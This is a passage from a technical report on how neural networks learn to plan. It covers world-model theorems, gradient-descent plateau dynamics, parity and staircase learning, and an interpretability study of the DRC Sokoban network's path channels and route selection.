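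People also seem to fall between the rows of the table. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) discusses an experiment in which people learned sequences of states that led to money. The amounts of money then changed for half of them, and the transitions between states changed for the other half. People adjusted significantly better to the new amounts, but they also adjusted somewhat to the new transitions. Planning can evidently be competent even when it is quite entangled.

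M does not have to be complete to be useful. If we stop the sum after k steps, we get

V_k = r + γPr + … + γᵏPᵏr

This is partial lookahead, in which the agent considers only rewards up to k steps away. With k = 1, the reward at C doesn't affect the cart at A, but with k = 2 the cart values A at the full 8.1. A recurrent network can compute this sum simply. Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023), in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*, show that if the connections between units match the transition probabilities, each round of activity extends the prediction by one transition. The network computes the truncated sum if it stops early, and an exact row of M if it runs until its activity settles.

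### A world model that is present but not separate

The transition matrix P can be calculated exactly from M and γ, since M⁻¹ = I − γP. A network that stored M would therefore contain a complete description of the state transitions under its current policy, but that description would not be a separate component. This distinction matters for a theorem that might seem to show that capable agents must have a world model as a separate component.

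Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that the behaviour of a sufficiently general agent reveals how its environment works. The environment must have finitely many states, all of them reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent sees the state fully and does not act at random. It accepts goals made up of several subgoals in sequence, and the number of subgoals is the depth of the goal. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so δ measures how far it falls short. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

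√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075 at depth 101 and about 0.024 at depth 1,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a warehouse door opens for the cart with an unknown probability. An operator asks the cart to signal left or right and then try the door ten times. The cart succeeds if it signalled left and the door opened at most k times, or if it signalled right and the door opened more than k times. A competent cart signals whichever outcome is more likely. If the true probability is 0.7, it will signal right for k = 6 and left for k = 7. By varying k and watching where the cart switches, the operator can tell that the probability is near 0.7 without looking inside the cart.

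The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal that must be achieved in its next step, while its behaviour reveals nothing definite about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the result to agents that randomize and to environments that they see only in part. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good average performance, rather than competence at every goal.

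Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model but have not shown that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem does not depend on the agent's architecture, so it would apply even to an enormous lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and history. An operator could recover the door's probability from the table, but the table would contain no component that computes it. The result counts against the idea that a very general agent could succeed without learning how the world works. But it does not support the separability premise, because that knowledge could be spread through the same weights that choose the actions.

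Nayebi's paper derives "informational modularity", but this is also a claim about information. If an agent faces several families of tasks, its memory has to preserve the distinctions each family depends on, though a single entangled memory could preserve them all.

### One weight in a corridor

The irreducibility argument is about how planning develops, so we also need an example of an entangled planner that improves gradually. Suppose an agent is in a long corridor, with a goal 1 to 8 squares to its left or right. All sixteen positions are equally likely, and the agent only has to choose the correct first move.

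The goal square carries a signal of 1. The network runs for seven rounds, and in each round every other square takes on w times the strongest signal next to it. The agent's own square passes nothing on, so only one side of the agent receives a signal. If the goal is d squares away, the square next to the agent on that side ends with a signal of w^(d−1), which is 1 when the goal is adjacent. The agent steps towards the signal if it is above 0.1 and otherwise guesses.

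With w = 0.5, the agent can read the signal from a goal four squares away (0.125) but not from one five squares away (0.0625). It therefore moves correctly for the nearer half of the goals and guesses for the rest, so it is right 75 per cent of the time. In the last column of the table, there is no cut-off. The agent always steps towards the side that seems stronger, but random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs the comparison.

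| w | Farthest readable goal | Correct with cut-off | Correct with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 square | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| 0.3 | 2 squares | 62.5% | 68.3% |
| 0.5 | 4 squares | 75% | 79.2% |
| 0.7 | 7 squares | 93.75% | 95.3% |
| 0.8 | 8 squares | 100% | 99.7% |

At w = 0 the agent has only a heuristic, which is to step onto the goal if it is adjacent. At w = 0.8 it responds correctly to goals eight moves away. Every increase in w in the table improves the agent's performance. The agent never has a world model without an evaluator, because the same weight is used for both prediction and evaluation. For example, an agent that can predict four squares ahead can also evaluate four squares ahead.

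The cut-off is a problem for gradient descent, though. As w rises from 0.11 to 0.31, the agent can read goals only up to two squares away, so its score does not change and the slope is zero. Noise removes these flat stretches, because a slightly stronger signal from a distant goal then tips the comparison in the right direction slightly more often, even if the signal is still faint. With noise, raising w from 0.20 to 0.21 improves the score from 64.7 to 65.0 per cent, and even the first step, from 0 to 0.01, adds half a percentage point.

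The single weight w encodes both adjacency and discounting. A signal passes between two squares only if a move connects them, and each extra square makes the goal count for less. A researcher could lower w to make the network predict that the way ahead is often blocked, but the same edit would make it discount distant goals more. Adjacency and discounting don't have to share a weight. Fang and colleagues keep the transition probabilities in the connections and use a separate gain, a single number that multiplies all the recurrent activity, to set how far ahead the network predicts. They can change the gain without retraining anything, so their network would pass a test that the corridor network fails.

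Even the corridor network is partly modular, because a separate input marks the goal square. An operator can move the mark, and the agent will head for the new place. The example also assumes that the network already runs in rounds and uses the same w on every square, so one small correction improves its lookahead everywhere. Most importantly, it assumes that the network already has a readout, which compares the two neighbouring signals and turns the result into a step. This readout is a selection mechanism, and it is useful from the beginning because the goal is sometimes adjacent.

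If we remove the adjacent goals, so that the goal is always at least two squares away, increasing either w or the readout brings no gain while the other is zero. With w = 0, no signal reaches the agent, and with no readout, the signal doesn't affect the agent's move. If both start at exactly zero, both slopes are zero, so gradient descent changes neither.

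## What gradient descent does with parts that need one another

Training normally starts from small random weights, so two parts of a planner are very unlikely to start at exactly zero. But they could easily start close to zero, and each would then give the other only a very small gradient. A model with three numbers is enough to work out how long gradient descent takes to build such parts.

### A product of three parts

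Let a, b and c be the strengths of the world model, the evaluator and the selection mechanism. Suppose the network's output is their product, the correct output is 1, and the loss is

L = (1 − abc)² / 2

This model keeps every assumption of the strongest form of the irreducibility argument except that a part must be either wholly present or wholly absent. The parts are distinct because each has its own number, and none is useful without the other two because the product is zero whenever one factor is zero.

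With very small steps, gradient descent changes a at the rate

da/dt = bc (1 − abc)

where t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The rates for b and c have the same form, with ac and ab in place of bc.

When a = b = c = 0, all three rates are zero and training never changes anything, so the irreducibility argument is right in this case. It is also right when one factor is 1 and the other two are zero. But when only one factor is zero, that factor grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two, so training starts to add the missing part immediately.

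The point where all three factors are zero is a saddle. The slopes are zero there, but the error falls in some directions, here when all three factors grow together. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the version with two factors and showed that the zero point is unstable, so a network that starts slightly away from it almost always leaves.

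If the three factors start at the same small positive value w, they stay equal, and

dw/dt = w² (1 − w³)

From w = 0.01, the factors take about 98 time units to reach 0.5. At time 90 they have grown tenfold, to 0.1, but the error has fallen by only 0.2 per cent. By time 98 it has fallen by 23 per cent. Only 1.4 time units later the factors reach 0.9, and 93 per cent of the error is gone. The long flat stretch is a plateau, and its length depends on how many factors start near zero:

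| Factors that start near zero | Time to reach 0.5 from 0.01 | Time to reach 0.5 from 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 98 | 998 |
| 4 | about 5,000 | about 500,000 |

A single factor has no plateau. With two, each grows in proportion to its own size, like money at compound interest, so starting ten times lower adds only about 2.3 time units. With three factors, starting ten times lower makes the wait ten times longer, and with four it makes the wait a hundred times longer. (A fourth factor could stand for whatever generates the options.)

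Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, proved that many real networks follow the same pattern. How the wait changes as the starting weights shrink depends on how many layers start with small weights, not on the total number of layers. With one such layer the wait stays the same, with two it grows logarithmically, and with three or more it grows as a power law. The proof covers networks with smooth activation functions and requires the target to have some simple correlation with the inputs. Their formula also predicted the waiting times of networks they trained on handwritten digits and small photographs.

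Mutual dependence therefore makes parts slower to build, but not impossible. Training stops when the computing budget runs out, however, and as Rawal and DeWeese point out, whatever has not emerged by then is missing from the final network. So a planner with four very weak parts might never appear.

Sharing weights shortens an entangled planner's plateau but does not by itself remove it. If a single weight w does all three jobs and the output is w³, gradient descent moves w three times as fast, and the wait falls from 98 time units to about 33. The corridor agent improved from the beginning because some goals were adjacent, which made even a very small w useful. Entanglement weakens the irreducibility argument mainly when it gives the shared weights some early use.

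### What shortens the wait and what lengthens it

The remaining parts develop much faster if training has already built one part for another purpose, as when the cart's predictions first served a heuristic. With c held at 1, the other two factors grow from 0.01 to 0.5 in 4.1 time units instead of 98. A partly built part also helps. If c starts at 0.1 and all three factors can change, reaching 0.5 takes about 28 time units.

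Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* on a circuit that also has three interdependent parts. They showed a small transformer two handwritten characters with random labels, then repeated one of the characters and asked for its label. To answer, the network must link each label to the character before it, match the repeated character to its earlier copy, and copy the right label to the output. The attention component that does the matching and copying is called an induction head. In ordinary training, the network guessed between the two labels for a long time, and then its accuracy rose abruptly from 50 to almost 100 per cent.

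The researchers then held some internal signals at ideal values throughout training. When they supplied the links between characters and labels, the abrupt change took about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. When they supplied everything except the copying, the error fell smoothly from the start. Their toy model, a product of three learned factors, behaved the same way. Supplying one factor shortened the plateau, and supplying two removed it.

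Large networks also contain many candidates for each part. Suppose the output is the sum of 100 products, each with its own three factors. If every factor starts at 0.01, the extra products barely help: the output reaches 0.125 at about time 91, compared with time 98 for a single product. Varying the starting values helps much more. If each factor starts with a size of either 0.01 or 0.03 and a random sign, about one product in sixteen is positive and has all three factors at size 0.03. These few products bring the output to 0.125 by about time 30. The rest have hardly grown by then, and most never will, because the error that drives their growth soon disappears.

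Singh and colleagues found a modest effect of this kind. Their network had eight attention heads in its second layer, and any one of them could learn the task with the other seven disabled throughout training. Some heads took longer than others, and all eight together learned slightly faster than a single head did.

Good heuristics can have the opposite effect and delay planning, which is a difficulty for the view that planning grows gradually out of them. Suppose a heuristic already supplies 90 per cent of the target, so that the output is 0.9 + abc. The remaining error is a tenth as large, so the factors at first grow a tenth as fast. Starting from 0.01, they take about 960 time units to reach half their final size, compared with 98 without the heuristic. The delay is much the same if the heuristic is perfect at nine junctions out of ten and planning matters only at the tenth. This also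 agrees with Rawal and DeWeese's formula, in which a signal one tenth as strong makes the wait ten times as long.

In the cart's invented history, more parcels arrived on time with every stage. But each improvement left less error to drive the next one, and the table did not show how long each stage would take.

A heuristic can still shorten the wait overall if it trains a part that the planner needs. Suppose the heuristic that supplies 90 per cent of the target has also brought c to 1. The other two factors then reach half their final size in about 29 time units, much sooner than three untrained factors would without any heuristic. If the planner can't use anything the heuristic has learned, the wait is 960 time units. Entanglement therefore matters more here than in the w³ example, because weights that already make predictions for a heuristic can also make them for a planner.

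The starting weights, which designers choose, also matter. Saxe and colleagues trained networks without nonlinear activation functions, some of them 100 layers deep, to recognise handwritten digits. With ordinary random weights, deeper networks took longer to learn. With random orthogonal matrices, which leave the length of every signal unchanged, the added depth no longer slowed learning. But a randomly chosen layer may pass signals on well and still predict nothing, so starting weights that speed up learning do not provide a world model.

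### When partial solutions earn something

In the product model, only the complete product reduces the error. Suppose instead that the loss also rewards a alone and the pair ab:

L = [ (1 − a)² + (1 − ab)² + (1 − abc)² ] / 2

Starting from 0.01, all three factors now pass 0.5 within about 2 time units. Training raises a first, which gives b a strong slope, and a and b together then give c a strong slope. The full product still depends on its three factors in the same way, but the delay has nearly disappeared.

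Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, found a dramatic example. Their inputs were strings of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1. One target was the product of the first ten numbers. The other was a "staircase" that added up all the shorter products on the way to it:

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀

The same network, with the same training settings, learned the staircase almost perfectly but made no progress on the single product. The researchers tracked the individual terms and found that the network learned them in order, from the shortest to the longest. They also proved that suitable networks can learn any function of this type efficiently if each term adds one variable to a term already in the function. The proof uses a method that trains one neuron at a time, but the experiment used ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

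This resembles the result with the digital organisms, which evolved EQU only when simpler functions also earned a reward. Here the learner is a neural network trained by gradient descent, so the comparison with planning no longer depends on an analogy with evolution.

When a network learns the function x₁ + x₁x₂x₃, adding x₂ alone does not reduce its error, so it has to find x₂ and x₃ together. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call the largest number of new inputs that must be found at once the leap of a function. They conjecture that with d inputs, training time grows roughly as d to the power of the leap (or as d² if the leap is 1), and they prove a version of this for some functions and two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, a leap of two would need on the order of 10,000 steps and a leap of three on the order of a million.

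For planning, this suggests counting how many new parts a network has to add between one useful stage and the next. A planner with many interdependent parts might still be easy to learn if each stage adds only one. If some training problems require one move of lookahead, others two and others three, success on the easier ones can reinforce the first parts of the mechanism needed for the harder ones.

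On a staircase, the error may fall in several drops, with a plateau before each. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning because the network passes close to one saddle after another and becomes more complex each time. In the networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, each association between inputs and outputs has its own product of weights, and the network learns the strongest associations first. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), researchers had proved this pattern for networks without nonlinear activation functions and for some with two layers, but nobody had proved that it holds throughout training in deeper networks.

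### Parity, where no partial solution helps

In a parity task, a partial solution is no more accurate than a random guess. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k. Suppose the right ones are the 3rd, 7th and 12th. Multiplying the 3rd, 7th and 11th uses two of the three right numbers but gives the correct answer exactly half the time.

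Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn small parities anyway. The inputs were strings of up to 30 numbers, of which up to four determined the answer. Ordinary training solved these tasks within 100,000 steps. The error usually stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

In a million runs of one task, no network finished far sooner than was typical. Random guessing would sometimes succeed almost immediately, so the networks were not finding the answer by chance. The time to a solution depended heavily on the starting weights and much less on which examples the network saw.

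Gradient descent can succeed here because it adjusts the weights gradually instead of testing one complete guess after another. Although every wrong guess has zero correlation with the answer, the gradients for the weights on the relevant inputs can differ slightly from the others. Each step enlarges the useful weights a little, and over many steps this singles out the right inputs. Barak and colleagues saw the weights move steadily during the plateau, while the error barely changed.

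They also analysed a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums. Each of its relevant weights grows at a rate equal to the product of the others, as the factors do in the early stage of our product model. They proved that when k is at least three, the network's error is at least 49 per cent for nearly all of its training time, and that this share of the training time approaches 100 per cent as the input gets longer.

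Another of their experiments tests the idea that the parts must be learnable one at a time. A deep network reached almost perfect accuracy on a parity task when they trained all its layers together, gradually. When they trained the layers one after another, each to do as well as it could alone, the network did no better than guessing.

The irreducibility argument also comes closest to being right in practice for parity. For a large class of learning methods, the number of steps needed to learn a parity of k out of n inputs has to grow roughly as n to the power k. There are 4,060 ways to choose three inputs from 30 but about 30 million ways to choose ten, and the network in the staircase experiment never learned the product of ten. A larger network doesn't solve the problem, because Barak and colleagues found that widening their networks brought diminishing gains in speed. If planning offered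 no more partial credit than a parity of ten inputs, we should not expect training to produce it.

### A proof that transformers can learn graph search

The proved result closest to planning appeared in November, when Ma and Sojoudi (2026) showed in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that gradient descent can teach a two-layer transformer to carry out depth-first search. Depth-first search explores a network of one-way links by moving to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and stepping back when there is not. The transformer takes a list of the links as input, then outputs the nodes it visits one at a time until it reaches the target.

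Two attention heads in the second layer determine which node the transformer visits next. One gives a high score to every node that the current node links to and cancels the score of any node already visited. The other gives a lower score to the node from which the search arrived. The transformer therefore steps back only when the current node has no links to unvisited nodes.

Ma and Sojoudi proved that this ability carries over to graphs the transformer has never seen. The loss shrinks towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes as the training graph. They also tested the transformer on 64,325 search positions from 300 random graphs with 16 nodes. It soon chose correctly in most of them, but positions where a node also linked back to the one before it took about 500 times as long to learn.

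The proof depends heavily on how they set up the training:

- They fixed the first layer in advance, together with the parts of the second layer that carry information to the output. Training adjusted only the matrices that determine where the two heads attend.
- Every example used the same small graph with its nodes renamed. Three links in a row led to a hub, and the hub had several dead ends.
- The examples showed a correct search step by step, so the transformer learned both going forward and stepping back from direct demonstrations.
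- The starting weights already leaned slightly the right way. From a completely uniform start, the head for stepping back can remain inactive for ever, much like the factors at zero in the product model.

The transformer also isn't a complete planner in this report's sense. The list of links gives it the world model, and it doesn't evaluate which unvisited neighbour is the better route to the target. Ma and Sojoudi designed deeper transformers that do look ahead. One with eight layers can check whether the target is within 33 moves before it chooses a direction. But they proved only that suitable weights exist, and left open whether training would find them.

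*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training by reward instead of by demonstration. Its analysis also specifies the trees and goals used in training and fixes some parameters to match a hand-designed solution.

These proofs show that gradient descent can arrive at a search procedure. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary training will build one from scratch, because the researchers supplied most of the machinery and, for depth-first search, a demonstration of every step.

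### Why a sudden improvement is weak evidence

In the product model, the factors grew tenfold before the error changed by one per cent, and the error dropped sharply only when their product became large enough to reduce it noticeably. Similarly, if a network plays badly for most of its training, then its error drops sharply and tests show that it now plans, it may have been developing the parts of its planner well before the drop.

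If the irreducibility argument were right and training could not assemble the parts, the error would stay where it was instead of dropping suddenly. In the parity experiments the drop never came early, though it sometimes should have if a lucky step were installing all the parts at once.

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) examines what changes inside small transformers before such a drop. In the main task, the network reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair (with sums wrapping round to zero at 17). During the plateau, it copied the first number correctly but failed on the sums. A growing share of its attention went to the right pairs well before the overall error fell.

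They then supplied different parts of the finished network from the start of training. Supplying the right attention pattern removed the plateau, while supplying the finished later layers or the finished encoding of the numbers made little difference. In the product model, supplying any of the three factors would have helped equally, but here most of the delay came from one slow part. So a sudden drop is not good evidence that several parts were equally far from ready.

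The induction head experiments show that parts can develop smoothly when a researcher supplies the others, but they do not track how far each part develops in an ordinary training run. Gopalani and Hu's attention measurements do, though only for one part of a very simple task.

A smooth error curve would not show that a planner's parts grew gradually, either. A network's average error can fall smoothly while it learns a thousand small skills abruptly, each at a different time. To find out how the parts developed, researchers have to measure them directly in copies of the network saved during training. They can only do this once they know what a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism look like inside a network that has learned to plan.

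## A Sokoban network whose planning has been taken apart

One of the most detailed accounts of learned planning is of the Sokoban network from the beginning of this report. Researchers have found weights in it that perform at least some of the functions of a world model, an evaluator and a selection mechanism, although its designers built in none of them. The network is therefore a good test of whether the parts of a learned planner have to be distinct.

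### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled warehouse until every box stands on a marked target. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner is stuck. If that corner is not a target, the player can no longer finish the level. Even a push that puts a box on a target can ruin the level by blocking the way to another box. These irreversible mistakes make the game a common test of planning.

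Guez and colleagues at DeepMind described the network, called DRC (for "deep repeated ConvLSTM"), in *An investigation of model-free planning*. They trained it on up to 900,000 levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 board. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box that reached a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and a small amount for every step.

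DRC stores its activations in grids called channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The most studied version has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. A kernel, a 3-by-3 table of weights, connects one channel to another. It calculates a square's new number from the old numbers at that square and its eight neighbours. The nine weights are the same everywhere on the board, so whatever the network learns about pushing a box on one square applies to all the others.

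Before each move, the network runs its three layers in order three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. The channels keep their contents from one move to the next, so the network can continue an unfinished computation. After the third pass, a small final network turns the last layer's activations into a probability for each move and an estimate of the total future reward.

After a billion training steps, DRC solved 99 per cent of new levels from the same source as its training levels. In the same test, a value iteration network, which has a planning loop built into its design, solved 56 per cent. When the researchers gave DRC more rounds of computation by making it stand still for several steps before its first move, it solved about 5 per cent more of a harder set of levels.

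Guez and colleagues defined planning by how a network behaves, including whether it copes with new situations, learns from few examples and makes good use of extra time. But a network might do all this with elaborate heuristics that happen to need several rounds of computation. Researchers had to look inside the network to find out whether it plans, and with what parts.

### A map of arrows

Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself in a DRC network they had trained on 8-by-8 boards. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe took the 32 activations at a single square in one layer and predicted the direction in which a box would next leave that square (up, down, left or right), or "never" if no box would. Another probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square.

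These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Giving them the neighbouring squares' activations as well hardly helped, so the network stores its forecast for each square at the matching place in its grids. Bush and colleagues had much less success reading off the agent's exact action one to ten steps ahead, so the plan is closer to a map of directions across the board than to a list of moves.

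They then watched the arrows change during the first few moves of a level. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. When two chains led different boxes to the same target, one of them later switched to another target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the arrows moved to a different route. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows moved to it in some levels but stayed on the longer route in others. A planner that kept comparing every available route would have taken the shortcut each time. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones.

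The chains take time to grow. In one set of levels, the obvious first push put a box on a target but blocked a corridor with another box and target at the far end. The network solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor had length 2, but needed three idle steps to do so when it had length 14. During those steps, a chain of arrows grew back from the far end, and the network changed its first push when the chain reached the entrance.

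Probes can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. A probe has a list of 32 numbers for each answer it can give. The researchers added the numbers for "never" to the activations on the short route and the numbers for the right direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted a change as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they did the same with random numbers of similar size.

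| What the researchers redirected | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 94.6% (random 33.7%) | 90.1% (random 29.8%) | 98.8% (random 27.8%) |
| A box's route | 56.2% (random 31.5%) | 72.7% (random 30.9%) | 80.6% (random 4.1%) |

The random numbers sometimes worked too, presumably because disturbing the short route can be enough to make the agent avoid it. Their success varied widely from one set to another. The probes' numbers worked much more reliably, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the map of arrows.

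The levels in this test were simple and hand-made. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on their own DRC network, using standard levels that require long plans. Changing the box plan at one square changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success in any of them. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped the box, which the network seemed to avoid even after the edit.

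The agent often walks in a small circle before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. It apparently learned in training to do this to give itself more time to plan. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at comparable moments in other levels, and when the researchers gave it six idle steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early circling disappeared.

None of these experiments separates prediction from evaluation. An arrow marked "never" could mean that a box cannot go that way, or that it can but should not. The next step was therefore to find out how the network computes the arrows.

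### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the 2024 network and inspected all 96 channels by hand. They found that they could read the plan without probes, because many single channels contain it. Twenty channels track the movement of boxes, each in one direction. If a box needs two pushes down and then two to the right, a "box-down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "box-right" channel on the next two. Ten more channels do the same for the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels.

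A map of arrows cannot easily represent a square that two boxes will cross in different directions at different times. The network solves this with separate short-term and long-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten moves and the forty or so after that. The arrow for the later crossing stays in a long-term channel until the first box has crossed, then moves to a short-term one.

To test whether the network relies on path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what chosen channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute them from a single view of the board. This removes a channel's memory without silencing it. Erasing the memory of all 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6 per cent, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by only 10.5 per cent. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also erased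 the memory of 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate fell by 41.3 per cent.

The network's long-term plan is therefore mainly in the path channels, but the other 37 channels still contribute something. Eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight help produce the next move, and the researchers could not interpret the remaining 21.

### How a route grows

A route begins when kernels that respond to the board itself activate path channels on squares next to boxes, targets and the agent. Other kernels then extend these short pieces of route one square at a time.

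Suppose a box stands in column 3 of an open row and its target is in column 7. The box-right channel becomes active at column 3. A forward extension kernel spreads this activation to column 4, because a box pushed right from column 3 arrives there and could go right again. The channel also becomes active at column 6, where one more push right would put the box on the target. A backward extension kernel spreads that activation to column 5. The channel is now active from column 3 to column 6, which gives a complete route to the target.

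These kernels, which encode how each push changes a box's position, are the clearest sign of a world model in the network. They are not a complete one, because on their own they would extend a route through a wall or past a target. Separate signals, which come directly from the board and from the channels that mark targets, prevent this by pushing the path channels' activation below zero on squares where a route has to stop.

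The extension kernels also encode a preference for straight routes. Linear kernels continue a route in the same direction, while turn kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from box-down to box-right. The linear kernels have larger weights, so a route turns only when it cannot easily go straight. The rules of Sokoban allow turns as readily as straight pushes, but the preference is sensible because the agent usually needs extra steps to walk around the box before a turn. The network does not store the penalty for these extra steps separately, but encodes the preference in the same weights that encode where a box will go.

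### How a route disappears

A hand-written search program usually handles a dead end by going back to an earlier position and trying something else. DRC gets a similar result with the same kernels that build its routes.

When a route runs into a wall, the path channel becomes strongly negative there. Extension kernels pass on negative activation as well as positive, so the negative activation spreads back along the route and erases it. In a level that Taufeeque and colleagues designed to show this, a route growing backward from a target came to a fork. It went straight on, because the weights for extending a route straight are larger than those for turning it, and hit a wall. It turned, continued and hit a second wall. Negative activation then spread back towards the fork and weakened the direction the route had taken there. The route grew in the other direction instead and eventually met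 the one growing forward from the box.

The researchers repeated this but made the activation at the second wall positive. The failed route no longer faded, and the network planned to push the box through the wall.

Taufeeque and colleagues also tested the backtracking mechanism in 512 levels. They looked for moments when a square on a route lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square's activation had been negative. They then made the neighbour's activation positive to see whether the route would survive. It survived in 85.1 per cent of cases in the long-term channels but in only 48.9 per cent in the short-term ones. The backtracking explanation is therefore well supported for distant moves but much less complete for imminent ones. They point out that short-term channels also become negative for other reasons, such as competition between directions and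 heuristics for avoiding traps.

### How one direction wins

Several routes can be active at once. In one test level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. At first, both routes appeared in the path channels with similar strength, but within two steps only one remained.

Inhibitory weights between the short-term channels cause this. At any square, each direction's channel suppresses the others and reinforces itself. This creates a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which a small advantage grows until only one direction is left. When the researchers set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels do not compete in this way, so a plan for later can survive even if it crosses a square that the agent will soon use differently.

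The self-reinforcing weights are slightly larger for some directions than for others, and this difference can decide which direction wins when they are otherwise tied.

The network still has to turn the winning route into a move. It copies the box's route into the agent's path channels, shifted by one square because the agent has to stand behind the box. Those channels have their own extension kernels, which find a way for the agent to reach the box. Another four channels, one for each direction, pick out the arrow on the agent's current square. Four more spread that direction over the whole board, and the final network reads the move from them.

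Interventions support this account. Overwriting these last four channels produced an alternative move in 99.7 per cent of 10,000 test positions, compared with 86.3 per cent for the box channels and 53.2 per cent for the agent channels. The agent channels probably scored lower because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included positions where it was.

### Why the network usually takes the shorter route

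During training, this network lost 0.1 points for each move, and it normally chooses short routes. Taufeeque and colleagues found no calculation in it that predicts the length of each route and subtracts the penalty, which is how a planner with a distinct evaluator could favor short routes.

The network's preference for short routes comes from timing. Activation spreads only a few squares in each round of computation, so the two ends of a short route usually meet before those of a long one. The completed route then strengthens, and winner-takes-all inhibition removes the others. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm, finds shortest routes for much the same reason. It explores all nearby squares before any distant ones, so the first route it completes is a shortest one, and it doesn't need to compare lengths.

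If this explanation is right, a long route should be able to beat a short one when given a head start. The researchers built a level with one route of 13 steps and another of 7, then set the network's starting activations by hand so that both routes were already drawn except for their last two squares. Both routes reached the target, but activation along the longer one arrived stronger. The network chose the 13-step route and erased the 7-step one. When the longer route instead started with three squares missing and the shorter one with two, the shorter route won.

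Each move loses 0.1 points, so the six extra steps would lower the score by at least 0.6 points. A planner that scored its predicted outcomes by the training reward would have rejected the longer route in both versions. The network instead favoured the route that activation could complete sooner and more strongly. This result shows that the preference for short routes depends on how the network builds its predictions. Because the starting state was artificial, the test does not show that the network often takes long routes in ordinary play.

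The network's value estimate, another candidate for an evaluator, probably counts the squares in a plan that the network has already drawn. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to reproduce this estimate. A probe given only each channel's average over the board explained between 95.2 and 99.5 per cent of the variation, depending on the layer. These averages roughly indicate how many squares a route covers, but not where it runs. The researchers also looked for separate scores for competing plans and found none.

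### Which parts are separate

In their later paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations in the path channels to a Q function, which gives a score for each action in each situation. The comparison is a good one in some respects. For each square and direction, a path channel holds a number that is high if the push belongs to a promising route and low if it leads to an obstacle, and the network uses these numbers to choose between directions. But the numbers are also its forecast of where the boxes will go. Most of the mechanisms belong to more than one part of a planner:

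| Mechanism | Prediction | Evaluation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension kernels | Encode where a pushed box goes | Pass on positive and negative activation; favour straight routes | None |
| Negative activation at obstacles | Marks impossible pushes | Weakens routes that need those pushes | Removes failed routes |
| Gradual spread of activation | Determines how far ahead a route extends | Favours short routes | Affects which route is completed first |
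| Winner-takes-all weights | Little or none | Slightly favour some directions | Leave one direction at each square |
| Next-move channels | None | None | Turn the plan into an action |

To test for entanglement, a researcher would have to try to reverse a prediction without changing the scoring. The wall experiment comes closest to this. When the researchers made the activation at the wall positive, the network planned as if a box could pass through the wall and as if that route were a good one. A modular planner could have predicted that the wall was open and still preferred another route. In DRC, one number represents both whether a push is possible and whether it is worth making.

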